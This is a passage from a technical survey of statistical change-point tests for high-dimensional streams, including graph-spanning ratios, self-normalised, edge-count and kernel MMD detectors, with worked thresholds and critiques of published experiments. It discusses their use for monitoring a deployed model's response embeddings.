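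A monitor that uses a pivotal statistic needs no fitted parameters because the unknown parameters cancel, but they cancel exactly only if the data follow the assumed family of distributions, here the normal.

### Squared distances in a window

Sun, Papagiannouli and Spokoiny (2022), in *High dimensional change-point detection*, extend the idea to vectors with more coordinates than the window has observations, and to the variance as well as the mean. They call their statistics *graph-spanning ratios* (GSRs). The window holds $2n$ observations, split into an older half and a newer half. A *complete graph* links every pair of observations in a set. Let $W_L$ be the sum of squared distances over all pairs in the older half, $W_R$ the same sum for the newer half, and $W$ the sum for the whole window. The ratios are

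$$R_\mu = \frac{W}{W_L + W_R}, \qquad R_{\sigma+} = \frac{W_R}{W_L}, \qquad R_{\sigma-} = \frac{W_L}{W_R}.$$

$R_\mu$ rises when the mean changes, $R_{\sigma+}$ when the data widen and $R_{\sigma-}$ when they narrow.

A short identity turns these into familiar quantities. For any $m$ points with average $\bar y$,

$$\sum_{i<j}\|y_i-y_j\|^2 = m\sum_{i}\|y_i-\bar y\|^2 .$$

This follows from writing each difference as $(y_i-\bar y)-(y_j-\bar y)$ and expanding the square. The cross terms add up to zero over all $i$ and $j$ because deviations from an average sum to zero. For the numbers 0, 1 and 5, the squared distances are 1, 25 and 16, which total 42 when each pair is counted once. The squared deviations from the average of 2 are 4, 1 and 9, which total 14, and three times 14 is 42.

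Now let $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ be the sums of squares of the two halves, each about its own average. Then $W_L = nQ_L$ and $W_R = nQ_R$, so $R_{\sigma+} = Q_R/Q_L$, which is simply the ratio of the two total variances. The sum of squares for the whole window is $Q_L + Q_R$ plus a term for the gap between the two averages, $\tfrac n2\|\bar y_L-\bar y_R\|^2$. Multiplying by $2n$ gives $W$, and hence

$$R_\mu = 2 + \frac{n\,\|\bar y_L-\bar y_R\|^2}{Q_L+Q_R}.$$

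The fraction compares scatter between the halves with scatter within them, as an analysis of variance does. The graph is therefore only a way of describing the calculation, and it makes the method look slower than it is. Sun and colleagues say each check takes time proportional to $n^2d$ for $d$ coordinates, but a monitor that keeps running sums of the vectors and their squared lengths can update all three ratios in time proportional to $d$.

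### Thresholds for normal data

Suppose the observations are independent and normal, and the coordinates are uncorrelated with a common variance $\sigma^2$. A sum of $k$ squared independent standard normal variables has a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, written $\chi^2_k$. Each half of the window loses one degree of freedom per coordinate to its own average, so $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ are each $\sigma^2$ times a $\chi^2_{(n-1)d}$ variable. The gap between the averages has variance $2\sigma^2/n$ in each coordinate, so the numerator $n\|\bar y_L-\bar y_R\|^2$ is $2\sigma^2$ times a $\chi^2_d$ variable, independent of the denominator. In both ratios $\sigma^2$ cancels. An F distribution is the ratio of two independent chi-squared variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom, so

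$$R_\mu - 2 \sim \frac{1}{n-1}F_{d,\,2(n-1)d}, \qquad R_{\sigma+},\,R_{\sigma-} \sim F_{(n-1)d,\,(n-1)d}.$$

Neither distribution depends on the mean or the variance. Implementations of the variance test should use this formula rather than the corollary in Sun and colleagues' appendix, which divides the threshold by $n-1$. With $n=30$, that division would put the threshold near 0.04. The ratio is normally close to 1, so every window would raise an alarm.

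With $n = 30$ and $d = 100$, the variance ratio has 2,900 degrees of freedom on each side and exceeds 1.076 in 2.5% of unchanged windows. If every variance rises by 10% and the window is split exactly at the change point, the ratio exceeds that threshold about 73% of the time. The corresponding threshold for $R_\mu$ is about 2.045, and $R_\mu$ has an even chance of exceeding it when the mean vector shifts by 1.4 standard deviations in total.

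These thresholds apply to a single window. A sliding monitor computes the ratios at every new observation, and neighbouring windows share most of their data, so Sun and colleagues set the threshold by simulation. They generate streams of standard normal vectors, record the largest ratio in each stream, and take the appropriate quantile of those maxima. Because the ratios are pivotal, standard normal vectors suffice for any $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the simulation can finish before monitoring begins. To use several window lengths at once, they divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the lengths and the three ratios.

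### Effective dimension

Real coordinates rarely have equal variances or zero correlation. For uncorrelated coordinates with different variances, Sun and colleagues replace $d$ in the F distributions by a smaller number $v$. Rotating the axes leaves all distances unchanged, so the same approximation works for any covariance matrix $\Sigma$ with

$$v = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}.$$

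This is the *effective dimension*. It equals $d$ when all directions have the same variance and approaches 1 when a single direction holds nearly all the variance. The formula comes from matching the mean and variance of $Q_L$ to those of a scaled chi-squared variable. If one of 100 directions has variance 79 and the other 99 have variance 1, the effective dimension is about 5.

The table gives the consequences for the variance ratio with $n = 30$ and $d = 100$.

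| Effective dimension | Unchanged windows above 1.076 | Correct 2.5% threshold | Chance of detecting a 10% rise in total variance at the correct threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 1.08 | 73% |
| 50 | 8% | 1.11 | 44% |
| 20 | 19% | 1.18 | 21% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.39 | 8% |

If the effective dimension is 5 but the monitor assumes 100, it would report a widening in a third of unchanged windows and a narrowing in another third. Correcting the threshold removes the false alarms but also most of the sensitivity, because 30 observations carry much less information about the total variance with five effective directions than with a hundred. The mean ratio has the same problem, and its threshold of 2.045 would flag about 26% of unchanged windows.

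Both versions of the GSR method have been applied to daily returns of the S&P 500 stocks, with $n = 32$, and both detected far more variance changes than mean changes. Stocks tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of 500 stocks had a correlation of 0.3, the effective dimension would be about 11, and a test using thresholds computed for 500 independent stocks would signal a widening in about 39% of unchanged windows. Some of the variance alarms may therefore be false, at least in the 2022 version.

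The GSR is exactly pivotal only for independent normal observations whose covariance is a multiple of the identity matrix. For other covariances, the threshold depends on $v$, which the operator has to estimate but can estimate without the covariance matrix. For four different reference observations, $\tfrac14\{(x_1-x_2)^\top(x_3-x_4)\}^2$ has expected value $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, and Wu and colleagues average such terms over the reference sample. Averaging $\tfrac12\|x_1-x_2\|^2$ over pairs estimates $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$. A later section reports measured values for activations.

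The variance ratio is also sensitive to the tails of the distribution. If the 100 coordinates are uncorrelated but follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, the ratio exceeds 1.076 in about 11% of unchanged windows. With uniform coordinates, which have no tails, it does so in about 0.1%. The mean ratio is much less sensitive because it depends on averages, which are closer to normal than the individual observations.

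Dependence over time distorts the mean ratio most. A correlation of 0.5 between successive observations triples the variance of a long average but hardly changes the scatter within each half. This makes $R_\mu - 2$ about three times its normal size. When the effective dimension is 100, the threshold is only 30% above normal, so nearly every unchanged window would raise an alarm.

### Resampled thresholds

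*High-Dimensional Change Point Detection via Graph Spanning Ratios* (Papagiannouli, Sun and Spokoiny, 2025) largely gives up the pivotal property. It draws whole vectors at random from a reference sample, with or without replacement, to build artificial streams without a change. It then computes the largest ratio in each stream and sets the threshold from those maxima. The artificial streams keep the correlations between coordinates and the heavy tails of the real data, so the operator doesn't have to estimate $v$ or assume normality. But drawing vectors at random destroys any dependence over time. For responses from one conversation, or for returns that alternate between calm and volatile months, the threshold for the mean ratio will still be too low.

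The drawback is that the monitor again needs a reference sample, which must represent the traffic in deployment. An error in that sample affects the threshold but not the statistic, which still compares recent observations with each other.

The 2025 version also allows the split to fall anywhere in the window, with $k$ observations before it and $2n-k$ after. It computes a separate threshold for every $k$ and then tightens them all so that the total false-alarm probability stays at the chosen level. Separate thresholds are essential here. As defined, the variance ratio for an unchanged stream centres on $(2n-k)/k$ instead of 1, which is 5 when 10 of 60 observations come before the split. (The formula for the mean ratio in the main text also contains a misprint, and the algorithm in the appendix has the correct one.)

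Off-centre splits let the monitor react before half the window has filled with new data, but they make changes in variance and mean harder to tell apart. With equal halves, a change in variance raises the numerator and denominator of the mean ratio in the same proportion, so it rarely triggers a mean alarm. With 50 observations before the split and 10 after, the last 10 strongly affect the gap between averages but have little effect on the pooled scatter. If their variance doubles while the mean stays fixed, the fraction in the mean ratio rises by about 59%. For 100 uncorrelated coordinates, that is well past the threshold, so the monitor would falsely report a change in mean.

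Two other possible graphs are the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the observations with the smallest total length, and the nearest-neighbour graph, which links each observation to the one closest to it. Papagiannouli and colleagues compared both with the complete graph on simulated networks of 30 nodes in which the probability of a link falls slightly from one half. For falls of 1/12 or more, all three detected nearly every change. For a fall of 1/48, the complete graph scored 0.74, the spanning tree 0.33 and the nearest-neighbour graph 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The loss isn't surprising, since a tree on 60 points uses only 59 of the 1,770 distances. The identity for squared distances also fails for the two sparser graphs, so the statistic no longer has an exact F distribution.

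### What the experiments measure

The main experiments use windows with $n = 35$ or 50, independent normal data and up to 500 coordinates. Each simulated sample has a 50% chance of containing a change at its midpoint. In one set of experiments every coordinate's mean shifts by $1/\sqrt[3]{d}$ standard deviations, and in the other every variance doubles. The table gives the scores for $n = 35$ and a nominal false-alarm probability of 2.5%. A dash means the covariance matrix the test needs cannot be inverted.

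| Test | Mean, $d=10$ | Mean, $d=100$ | Mean, $d=500$ | Variance, $d=10$ | Variance, $d=100$ | Variance, $d=500$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal likelihood ratio | 0.67 | – | – | 0.61 | – | – |
| Hotelling's $T^2$ | 0.99 | – | – | 0.13 | – | – |
| Edge counting | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Kernel | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Complete-graph GSR | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

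Papagiannouli and colleagues call these scores detection power, but each score is the geometric mean of power in the usual sense (the probability of detecting a real change) and overall accuracy. A test that flagged 2.5% of samples at random would score about 0.11, so Hotelling's score of 0.13 for variance is close to chance. A score of 0.44 corresponds to detecting about 30% of the changes. Near the top of the scale, the score and the usual power are almost equal.

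The bigger problem is that the tested change is too easy to detect. Doubling all 500 variances provides about 77 nats of evidence per observation, and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 requires only about 9. The squared length of a standard normal vector with 500 coordinates averages 500, with a standard deviation of 32. After the change it averages 1,000, so a single observation is enough to detect the change. The zeros for edge counting show a real weakness of that test, but the GSR's 0.98 is little evidence of how small a change the GSR can detect. The formula suggests that, on ideal data, a rise of only 5% in all 500 variances should cross the GSR's threshold in about 89% of windows. The tables omit the harder cases, with correlated coordinates and changes in a few directions.

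The experiments with non-normal data use uniform coordinates, which are the least likely to cause false alarms in a variance ratio. With 500 coordinates and $n=35$, the GSR scores only 0.52 for a mean shift, which doesn't fit the described set-up. Measured in standard deviations, the stated shift is about 3.5 times the one in the normal experiments, where the score is 0.98, so it should be easy to detect. Either the simulated shift was smaller than the printed one or the entry is wrong.

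Sun and colleagues had earlier tested the sliding version on 1,000 streams of 100 observations, with $n = 20$, 35 and 50 running together and a total false-alarm probability of 6%. The scores were 0.98 or 0.99 for both kinds of change from 10 to 500 coordinates, and the observed false-alarm rates were 3% to 6%. Because these rates are per 100 observations, a service with 10,000 responses a day would have roughly six false alarms daily at the 6% rate. Neither version has a reported average run length or detection delay.

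### What the theory covers

For normal data with equal, uncorrelated variances, the thresholds are exact at any window length. For other distributions, Papagiannouli and colleagues prove that resampling gives the right false-alarm probability only if the number of observations is much larger than the square of the number of coordinates, $d^2 \ll n$. Their error bound is proportional to $\sqrt{d^2/n} + d^2/n$. In the experiments, $d^2/n$ is about 7,000 with 500 coordinates and $n = 35$, and still 2 with 10 coordinates and $n = 50$. A bound on a probability error is uninformative once it exceeds 1, so the theorem covers none of the high-dimensional experiments. For a 384-coordinate embedding, it would require far more than 147,000 observations.

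The proof for a sliding window has another gap. It assumes that if the real and resampled distributions agree at one position, they also agree for the maximum over all positions. That does not follow, because the maximum also depends on how the ratios at different positions vary together.

Resampling may well still work for the variance ratio with a reference sample of ordinary size, because the ratio depends on only two total sums of squares, whereas the bound covers the joint behaviour of hundreds of averages. The evidence for this is empirical, but an operator can check it by counting alarms on reference data kept out of the resampling.

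The detection results also leave open whether the GSR does as well as any test could. Both versions prove that no test can reliably detect a separation between the halves smaller than a multiple of $\sqrt{nd}$. They also prove that the GSR succeeds once the separation exceeds a size that grows like $d$, but this is much larger than $\sqrt{nd}$ when the coordinates greatly outnumber the observations.

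### Changes that leave the total variance alone

The variance ratio compares total variances, so it has no power against a covariance change that leaves the trace the same. When the direction with variance 4 turned by 30°, the change provided 0.28 nats of information per observation, but the total variance stayed at 103, so the ratio centres on 1 both before and after. The total also stays the same if two coordinates become correlated, or if half the variances rise and the other half fall by the same amount. When 5% of responses moved six standard deviations in one direction, the total rose only from 100 to 101.7, and with $n = 30$, fewer than one window in ten would cross the threshold of 1.076.

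Rescaling embeddings to length 1 adds another limit, because their total variance can't exceed 1. If it starts at 0.8, the underlying ratio of new to old variance can't exceed 1.25. At an effective dimension of 5, where the correct threshold is 1.39, the test would usually miss even the largest possible increase in variance.

A simple remedy for some of these cases is to compute the variance ratio separately for several groups of directions, such as the leading directions of the reference covariance and all the rest. A rotation that moves variance from one group to another then changes both groups' totals. However, this approach requires a fitted covariance, which the pivotal statistic was meant to avoid.

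### Cancelling dependence over time

The mean ratio fails on dependent data because its denominator measures the scatter of individual observations, while its numerator depends on the variability of averages. That variability follows from the scatter when observations are independent, but depends on the long-run variance when they are not. Estimating the long-run variance requires choosing how many time lags to include, and a poor choice distorts the false-alarm rate.

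*Self-normalisation* avoids estimating the long-run variance. It divides the gap between the averages of two stretches by a quantity computed from running sums of the same data, such as how much those sums fluctuate within each stretch. If dependence triples the long-run variance, the gap and the denominator both grow by a factor of $\sqrt3$, so their ratio stays the same. The denominator remains random however long the series is, instead of converging to the true long-run standard deviation, but its distribution is known up to the unknown scale factor, and the threshold allows for this randomness.

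Dette and Gösmann (2018), in *A likelihood ratio approach to sequential change point detection*, were to their knowledge the first to use the idea for sequential monitoring. After a reference sample of $m$ observations and $k$ monitored ones, their basic statistic is

$$\frac{1}{m^3}\max_{0\le j<k}(m+j)^2(k-j)^2\,(\hat\theta_{\text{before}}-\hat\theta_{\text{after}})^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\hat\theta_{\text{before}}-\hat\theta_{\text{after}}),$$

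where $\hat\theta_{\text{before}}$ is an estimate from the first $m+j$ observations, $\hat\theta_{\text{after}}$ is one from the last $k-j$, and $\hat\Sigma$ estimates the long-run covariance. The parameter $\theta$ can be a mean, a variance or a correlation, so the same scheme monitors the average and the spread. The self-normalised version does without $\hat\Sigma$. The threshold limits the probability of any false alarm over a monitoring period of fixed length.

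The theory assumes a fixed number of parameters and a long reference sample, so it suits a record of a few scores better than an embedding. Like the sample covariance of a short window, the normalising matrix has no inverse in high dimensions. *Inference for Change Points in High Dimensional Data via Self-Normalization* (2019) avoids this problem by first reducing the comparison to a single number, so that the normaliser is also a number. The comparison estimates the squared distance between two mean vectors and, like Li's window statistic, leaves out products of an observation with itself. *Practically significant change points in high dimension* (2025) applies self-normalisation to high-dimensional time series and tests whether a change exceeds a chosen size, which is often closer to what an operator wants to know than whether the change is exactly zero. Both tests are retrospective.

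Wu and colleagues turned the 2019 approach into a sequential monitor but left out the self-normalisation because it takes more computation, reduces power slightly, and seemed unnecessary to them when a reference sample is available. Instead, they divide by an estimate of $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$ from that sample. For a large sample, the statistic has a known distribution that doesn't involve the covariance matrix, so it is pivotal in the limit, although it contains one fitted number. They assume observations are independent over time, so this estimate does not correct for dependence between successive responses.

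Wu and colleagues combine a statistic for dense changes, based on the squared differences between means, with one for sparse changes, based on sixth powers. The two statistics are independent in large samples, which makes it easy to divide the false-alarm probability between them. Wu and colleagues ran simulations with 50 coordinates, a reference sample of 100 and a nominal false-alarm probability of 10%. When they raised the correlation between neighbouring coordinates from 0 to 0.8, the false-alarm rate rose from 8.6% to 13.5% for the dense statistic, fell from 4.8% to 2.8% for the sparse one, and rose from 6.7% to 8.5% for the combination. The rate for a rival method that assumes independent coordinates rose from 10.5% to 40.9%. For Mei's method, which also assumes independence, the rate fell from 9.4% to zero, and the method lost all its power.

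The limit distribution also requires $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^4)$ to be small compared with $\{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)\}^2$, which means that a few directions must not dominate. The ratio is 0.01 for 100 equal variances but 0.97 for the example with an effective dimension of 5, so the theory does not apply to that example. A few dominant directions change the shape of the statistic's distribution, and dividing by a fitted number corrects only its scale. Correlation of 0.8 between neighbours is a milder case, with an effective dimension of about 11 out of 50.

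None of these tests is sequential, high-dimensional and self-normalised at once. The existing monitors for dependent high-dimensional streams, such as Gösmann and colleagues' monitor, estimate a long-run variance for every coordinate.

### When the variance itself changes

Self-normalisation relies on cancelling a single unknown factor that multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. Heinrichs and Mies (2026), in *Self-normalised change point tests that remain pivotal under non-stationarity*, explain why this fails when the variance changes over time, and propose a fix. The running sum of the data behaves like Brownian motion (a continuous random walk) multiplied by a constant if the variance is constant, but like Brownian motion whose time runs faster when the variance is higher if the variance changes. The usual numerator and denominator depend on these changes in speed in different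 ways, so there is no common factor to cancel.

The fix uses quantities that an uneven clock cannot change, such as the maximum height of a path, which stays the same when the motion speeds up or slows down. If the mean is constant, the running sum follows a straight line apart from noise, and each jump in the mean adds a bend. To test for any change, Heinrichs and Mies measure how far the running sum departs from the best single straight line and divide by how far it departs from the best fit with $k$ extra line segments. A large ratio means that allowing jumps improves the fit substantially. They take the largest weighted ratio over several values of $k$.

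The exact distribution of this ratio still depends on the clock, because straight lines do not stay straight when the clock runs unevenly. Rising segments still rise and falling segments still fall, so Heinrichs and Mies compute the threshold from the best fit to Brownian motion by segments that only rise or only fall. This fit is at least as close as the best fit by straight lines, which makes the threshold safe for every possible clock, though often higher than necessary.

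The table shows how often each test wrongly reported a change in mean in independent data, at a nominal rate of 5%. The older test is Xiaofeng Shao and Xianyang Zhang's self-normalised test.

| Standard deviation over the series | Observations | Older test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Constant | 500 | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Triples steadily | 100 | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Triples steadily | 500 | 8.6% | 0.0% |
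| Concentrated at the end | 100 | 50.6% | 78.2% |
| Concentrated at the end | 200 | 53.4% | 6.1% |
| Concentrated at the end | 500 | 50.4% | 0.0% |

In the concentrated case, the standard deviation grows with the tenth power of time, so half of the total variance falls in the last 3% of the series. With 100 observations, that half comes from about three data points, which are too few for the running sum to resemble Brownian motion however time is rescaled, so the new test fails too. The new test recovers with more data, but the older one does not.

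For a single jump in the middle of a series with constant variance, the new test detected 76% of changes with 100 observations and 99.5% with 200, while the older test detected all of them. With three jumps, however, the older test detected almost none at any length, and the new test's detection rate rose from 11% with 100 observations to 100% with 500.

For a deployed model, the size of the problem depends on how unevenly the variance is spread. A steady tripling of the standard deviation, which would be a large daily cycle, raised the older test's false-alarm rate only to 7–9%, or to 13–15% when the data were also dependent over time. A burst of highly varied traffic at the end of a quiet period is much worse, and may be the very change in spread that the operator wants to detect. In that case, the self-normalised test would detect a real change but misclassify it as a change of mean.

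The new test examines a finished series of single numbers, so it can't replace a live monitor of embeddings. An operator could still run it each night on one number per response, such as the squared distance from the reference mean. A jump in its average indicates a change in the total variance or a large shift of the mean. Heinrichs and Mies point out that the test is unreliable against smooth changes, such as a slow drift, at any sample size, because extra line segments never fit a curve exactly and the denominator stays large.

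## Tests that do not specify the kind of change in advance

Each test described so far monitors a summary chosen in advance, such as the mean vector or the total variance, and may miss a change that doesn't affect it. Other tests compare whole distributions, using which observations resemble each other, a similarity score averaged over pairs, or a classifier trained during monitoring to tell the distributions apart. Many of these tests can in principle detect any change, but some are far worse at detecting changes in spread than changes in mean.

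### Counting links between neighbours

An edge-count test takes the $L$ most recent observations and links each one to its $k$ nearest neighbours. For each possible change point in the window, it counts the links that join an older observation to a newer one. If nothing has changed, links cross the split as often as they would if the observations were shuffled. If the distribution has changed, observations mostly have neighbours on their own side of the split, so fewer links cross. With $L=200$ and $k=5$ there are 1,000 links, and about 502 should cross an even split by chance. The test needs only a distance between observations, so it also works on images or networks.

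Chu and Chen (2018), in *Sequential Change-point Detection for High-dimensional and non-Euclidean Data*, show that a change in variance can make a test based on this count less effective. In their example, the mean vector of 100 coordinates shifts by 2.5 standard deviations in total. When every standard deviation also falls to 0.75, the two distributions differ more, but the test takes longer on average to raise an alarm.

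This happens because old observations in that example are closer, on average, to new ones than to each other. The average squared distance is 200 between two old observations, about 163 between an old one and a new one, and about 113 between two new ones. Old observations therefore find most of their nearest neighbours among the new ones. In the extreme case of an even split in which every observation's neighbours are new, the 500 links from new observations stay within their group and the 500 from old observations cross to the other group. This is almost exactly the number of crossing links expected by chance, so the count looks normal. The same effect probably also explains why edge counting scored zero against doubled variances in the earlier comparison with the graph-spanning ratio.

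Chu and Chen's remedy is to count the links within the older group, $R_1$, and within the newer group, $R_2$, separately. A shift in the mean raises both. A change in spread raises the count in the tighter group and lowers it in the wider one, so in the extreme case $R_1$ falls from about 249 to 0 and $R_2$ rises from 249 to 500. They form two standardised statistics:

- $Z_w$, a weighted sum of $R_1$ and $R_2$, responds to changes in mean.
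- $Z_{\text{diff}}$, based on $R_1 - R_2$, responds to changes in spread. It is positive for a widening and negative for a narrowing.

The test can then use $S = Z_w^2 + Z_{\text{diff}}^2$ or $M = \max(|Z_{\text{diff}}|, Z_w)$. The printed definition of $Z_{\text{diff}}$ divides by the variance, but an implementation should divide by the standard deviation.

The table gives the percentage of changes each test detected within 50 observations, with the percentage within 100 in brackets. The data are normal and the ARL is 10,000. In the last three columns, the mean shifts less than in the others, and the variance also falls in a fifth of the coordinates. A dash means the test cannot run.

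| Test | Mean, 10 coordinates | Mean, 100 | Mean, 1,000 | Mean and spread, 10 | Mean and spread, 100 | Mean and spread, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotelling's $T^2$ | 49 (92) | 3 (78) | – | 0 (5) | 0 (0) | – |
| Normal likelihood ratio | 2 (8) | – | – | 16 (85) | – | – |
| Plain count | 9 (32) | 23 (84) | 18 (86) | 3 (28) | 9 (51) | 7 (36) |
| $Z_w$ | 11 (35) | 45 (81) | 48 (82) | 15 (33) | 17 (28) | 8 (15) |
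| $S$ | 10 (28) | 34 (74) | 39 (77) | 23 (51) | 76 (87) | 73 (85) |
| $M$ | 12 (31) | 41 (80) | 45 (82) | 18 (41) | 77 (88) | 75 (84) |

With 100 or more coordinates, $M$ detects pure mean changes at a rate a few percentage points lower than $Z_w$, but it detects far more changes when the spread changes too. This advantage does not require normal data. With 1,000 log-normal coordinates and a change in the variance parameter, $M$ detected 82% of changes within 50 observations, while the plain count detected 16%.

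These tests are less sensitive than tests designed for a specific kind of change, because a list of neighbours discards most of the information in the distances. The mean shift for 100 coordinates is 1.8 standard deviations. The earlier calculation for independent coordinates gives a test on the sum of squared averages an even chance of detecting that shift after about 15 observations if the reference mean is known. $M$ detects only 41% of such shifts within 50 observations.

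Every change in variance in Chu and Chen's tables is a decrease, which should be easier to detect than an increase. For groups of given sizes, $R_1-R_2$ depends only on how many links point to each group. If 25 of the 200 observations are new, they normally receive about 125 of the 1,000 links. A decrease in variance can raise that number to several times its normal value, while an increase can lower it no further than zero.

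Both standardised counts also assume that every ordering of the responses in the window is equally likely when nothing has changed. Consecutive responses from the same conversation resemble each other, so fewer links cross any split and false alarms become more frequent.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

A *kernel* scores the similarity of two observations. The usual choice, called Gaussian, gives identical observations a score of 1 and lets the score fall towards 0 as the distance between them grows:

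$$k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/(2\gamma^2)}.$$ The *bandwidth* $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the old distribution, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the new one, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y).$$

If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only in that case.

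The name MMD comes from an equivalent definition, which *Scan B-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2015) gives first. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over all functions of one observation up to a fixed size. The kernel determines how size is measured. The function that gives the largest difference is called the *witness function*. For a change from old to new, it is proportional to an observation's average similarity to new data minus its average similarity to old data.

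Computing the MMD over all pairs in a growing stream soon becomes too slow. The scan B-statistic of Li and colleagues compares the latest $B$ observations with each of $N$ reference blocks of the same size. It averages the $N$ estimates of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ and divides the average by its standard deviation under no change. Using blocks keeps the computation per step constant, and every comparison reuses the latest block because recent data are scarce. But with $B = 50$, the latest block still contains 40 pre-change observations ten steps after a change.

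One response was to accumulate evidence as Page did. Flynn and Yoo's *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) replaces the log-likelihood ratio in the CUSUM with a quick but less powerful estimate of the MMD. *Model-Free Change Point Detection for Mixing Processes* (2023) uses the full estimate for each block and, because that estimate is positive even when nothing has changed, subtracts a constant $\Delta$ before adding it to the total. The total then drifts down in normal operation, but it also drifts down after a change too small to push the average estimate above $\Delta$.

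Wei and Xie (2022), in *Online Kernel CUSUM for Change-Point Detection*, instead compute the scan B-statistic for every block size from 2 up to a window length $w$ and take the largest. Some block size then nearly always matches the stretch since the change. Intermediate results carry over from one size to the next, so the search costs no more, in order of magnitude, than a single scan with $B=w$. In simulations with 20 coordinates, it detected changes sooner than the scan B-statistic at the same ARL. For a threshold of $b$ standard deviations, the ARL is approximately

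$$\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,b\,e^{b^2/2}}{w},$$

and the delay is proportional to $b/\mathrm{MMD}^2$. Wei and Xie show that a window proportional to $\ln(\mathrm{ARL})$ loses little compared with unlimited memory, but the necessary length is also inversely proportional to $\mathrm{MMD}^2$. If the delay with unlimited memory would exceed $w$, the test usually raises no alarm in any reasonable time.

### How sensitive kernel tests are to spread

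All of this makes the size of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ decisive, and for normal data it has a closed form. Jiang and Bodenham (2026), in *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection*, give the average similarity within a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$ as $\det(I + 2\Sigma/\gamma^2)^{-1/2}$, and the average between two distributions follows in the same way. They set $\gamma^2$ to half the median squared distance between observations, the common *median heuristic*. For $d$ independent coordinates of variance 1, that makes $\gamma^2$ about $d$. When $d$ is large and the change small, the closed form then reduces to

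$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac1e\left[\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{d} + \frac{(\Delta\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{4d^2} + \frac{\|\Delta\Sigma\|^2}{2d^2}\right],$$

where $\Delta$ marks a change and $\|\Delta\Sigma\|^2$ is the sum of squared changes in all entries of the covariance matrix. The mean term is divided by $d$ and the spread terms by $d^2$. With this bandwidth, a kernel test in many dimensions is mostly a test of the mean.

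The next table applies the exact formulas to changes from earlier sections, with 100 coordinates, a large reference sample and a threshold of five standard deviations. That threshold gives an ARL of about 11,000 when $w=300$. The mean shift in the first row provides the same evidence as the 10% rise in the second row.

| Change | $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ | Observations for the kernel test to reach its threshold | Lorden's bound at an ARL of 10,000 |
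|---|---|---|---|
| Every mean moves by 0.07 standard deviations | 0.0017 | 150 | 39 |
| Every variance rises by 10% | 0.0009 | 300 | 39 |
| 5% of responses move six standard deviations in one direction | 0.0003 | 860 | 13 |
| A direction with variance 4 turns by 30° | 0.00007 | 3,800 | 33 |

The bound in the third row uses all the evidence in the altered distribution, about 0.70 nats per observation, and not only the 0.36 nats in its variance. A real delay would still be about 20 observations or more, because the first altered response takes that long to appear on average. The last two changes would need a window far longer than the 50 to 80 observations in Wei and Xie's simulations. Extra dimensions also reduce power when the change stays the same. For a mean shift of fixed total length, the signal falls as $1/d$ but the noise only as $1/\sqrt d$, so going from 100 coordinates to 384 roughly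 doubles the delay.

A smaller bandwidth gives more weight to spread. In the same calculation, halving $\gamma$ cuts the wait for the 10% rise from 300 observations to about 100, and lengthens the wait for the mean shift only from 150 to 170. But when Wei and Xie tested a ninefold rise in the variances of 20 coordinates, halving the median bandwidth increased the delay, as did enlarging it tenfold or more. A narrow kernel assigns little similarity even to pairs of normal observations, so a large increase in spread can reduce it only slightly. An operator who cares about small changes in spread should test bandwidths on simulated changes of that kind instead of accepting the default.

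Jiang and Bodenham's own detector has nearly the opposite bias. It tracks the average similarity among past observations, giving recent ones more weight, and discounts older data faster when a new observation differs from the weighted past. The closed form for average similarity contains $\Sigma$ but not the mean. An increase in spread therefore lowers the statistic permanently, while a shift in the mean lowers it only as long as observations from before and after the shift both carry weight. If this temporary drop doesn't cross the threshold, the detector misses the shift. A rotation also has only a temporary effect, because it leaves the determinant of $\Sigma$ unchanged.

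They compared it with other fast kernel detectors on 20 normally distributed coordinates, with an average run length (ARL) near 500 and only 50 observations for the detectors to settle before monitoring began. Online RFF MMD approximates the kernel with random sines and cosines, and MMDEW stores past data in windows whose size grows exponentially with age.

| Change | Evidence (nats per observation) | Adaptive detector: average delay | Online RFF MMD | MMDEW |
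|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mean +1 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 179 |
| Every mean −4 | 160 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Every variance × 0.3 | 5.0 | 13 | 25 | 671 |
| Every variance × 2.5 | 5.8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

All three methods took longer to detect the narrowing than the widening, although the two changes provide similar evidence. All the changes in the table are very large: at an ARL of 500, Lorden's bound is under two observations in every row. We can therefore learn little from the table about the small shifts that an operator would struggle to notice by other means.

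### Betting against "no change"

Kernel tests fix their measure of difference in advance, and their thresholds depend on the distribution before the change. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start from the false-alarm guarantee and leave the rest open. An *e-detector* is a non-negative running total $M_t$, computed from the data so far, that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

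for every stopping time $\tau$ when nothing has changed. The inequality has to hold for every distribution that counts as normal. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm the first time $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. If the alarm is certain to come eventually, then at that moment $M_\tau \ge 1/\alpha$, and so

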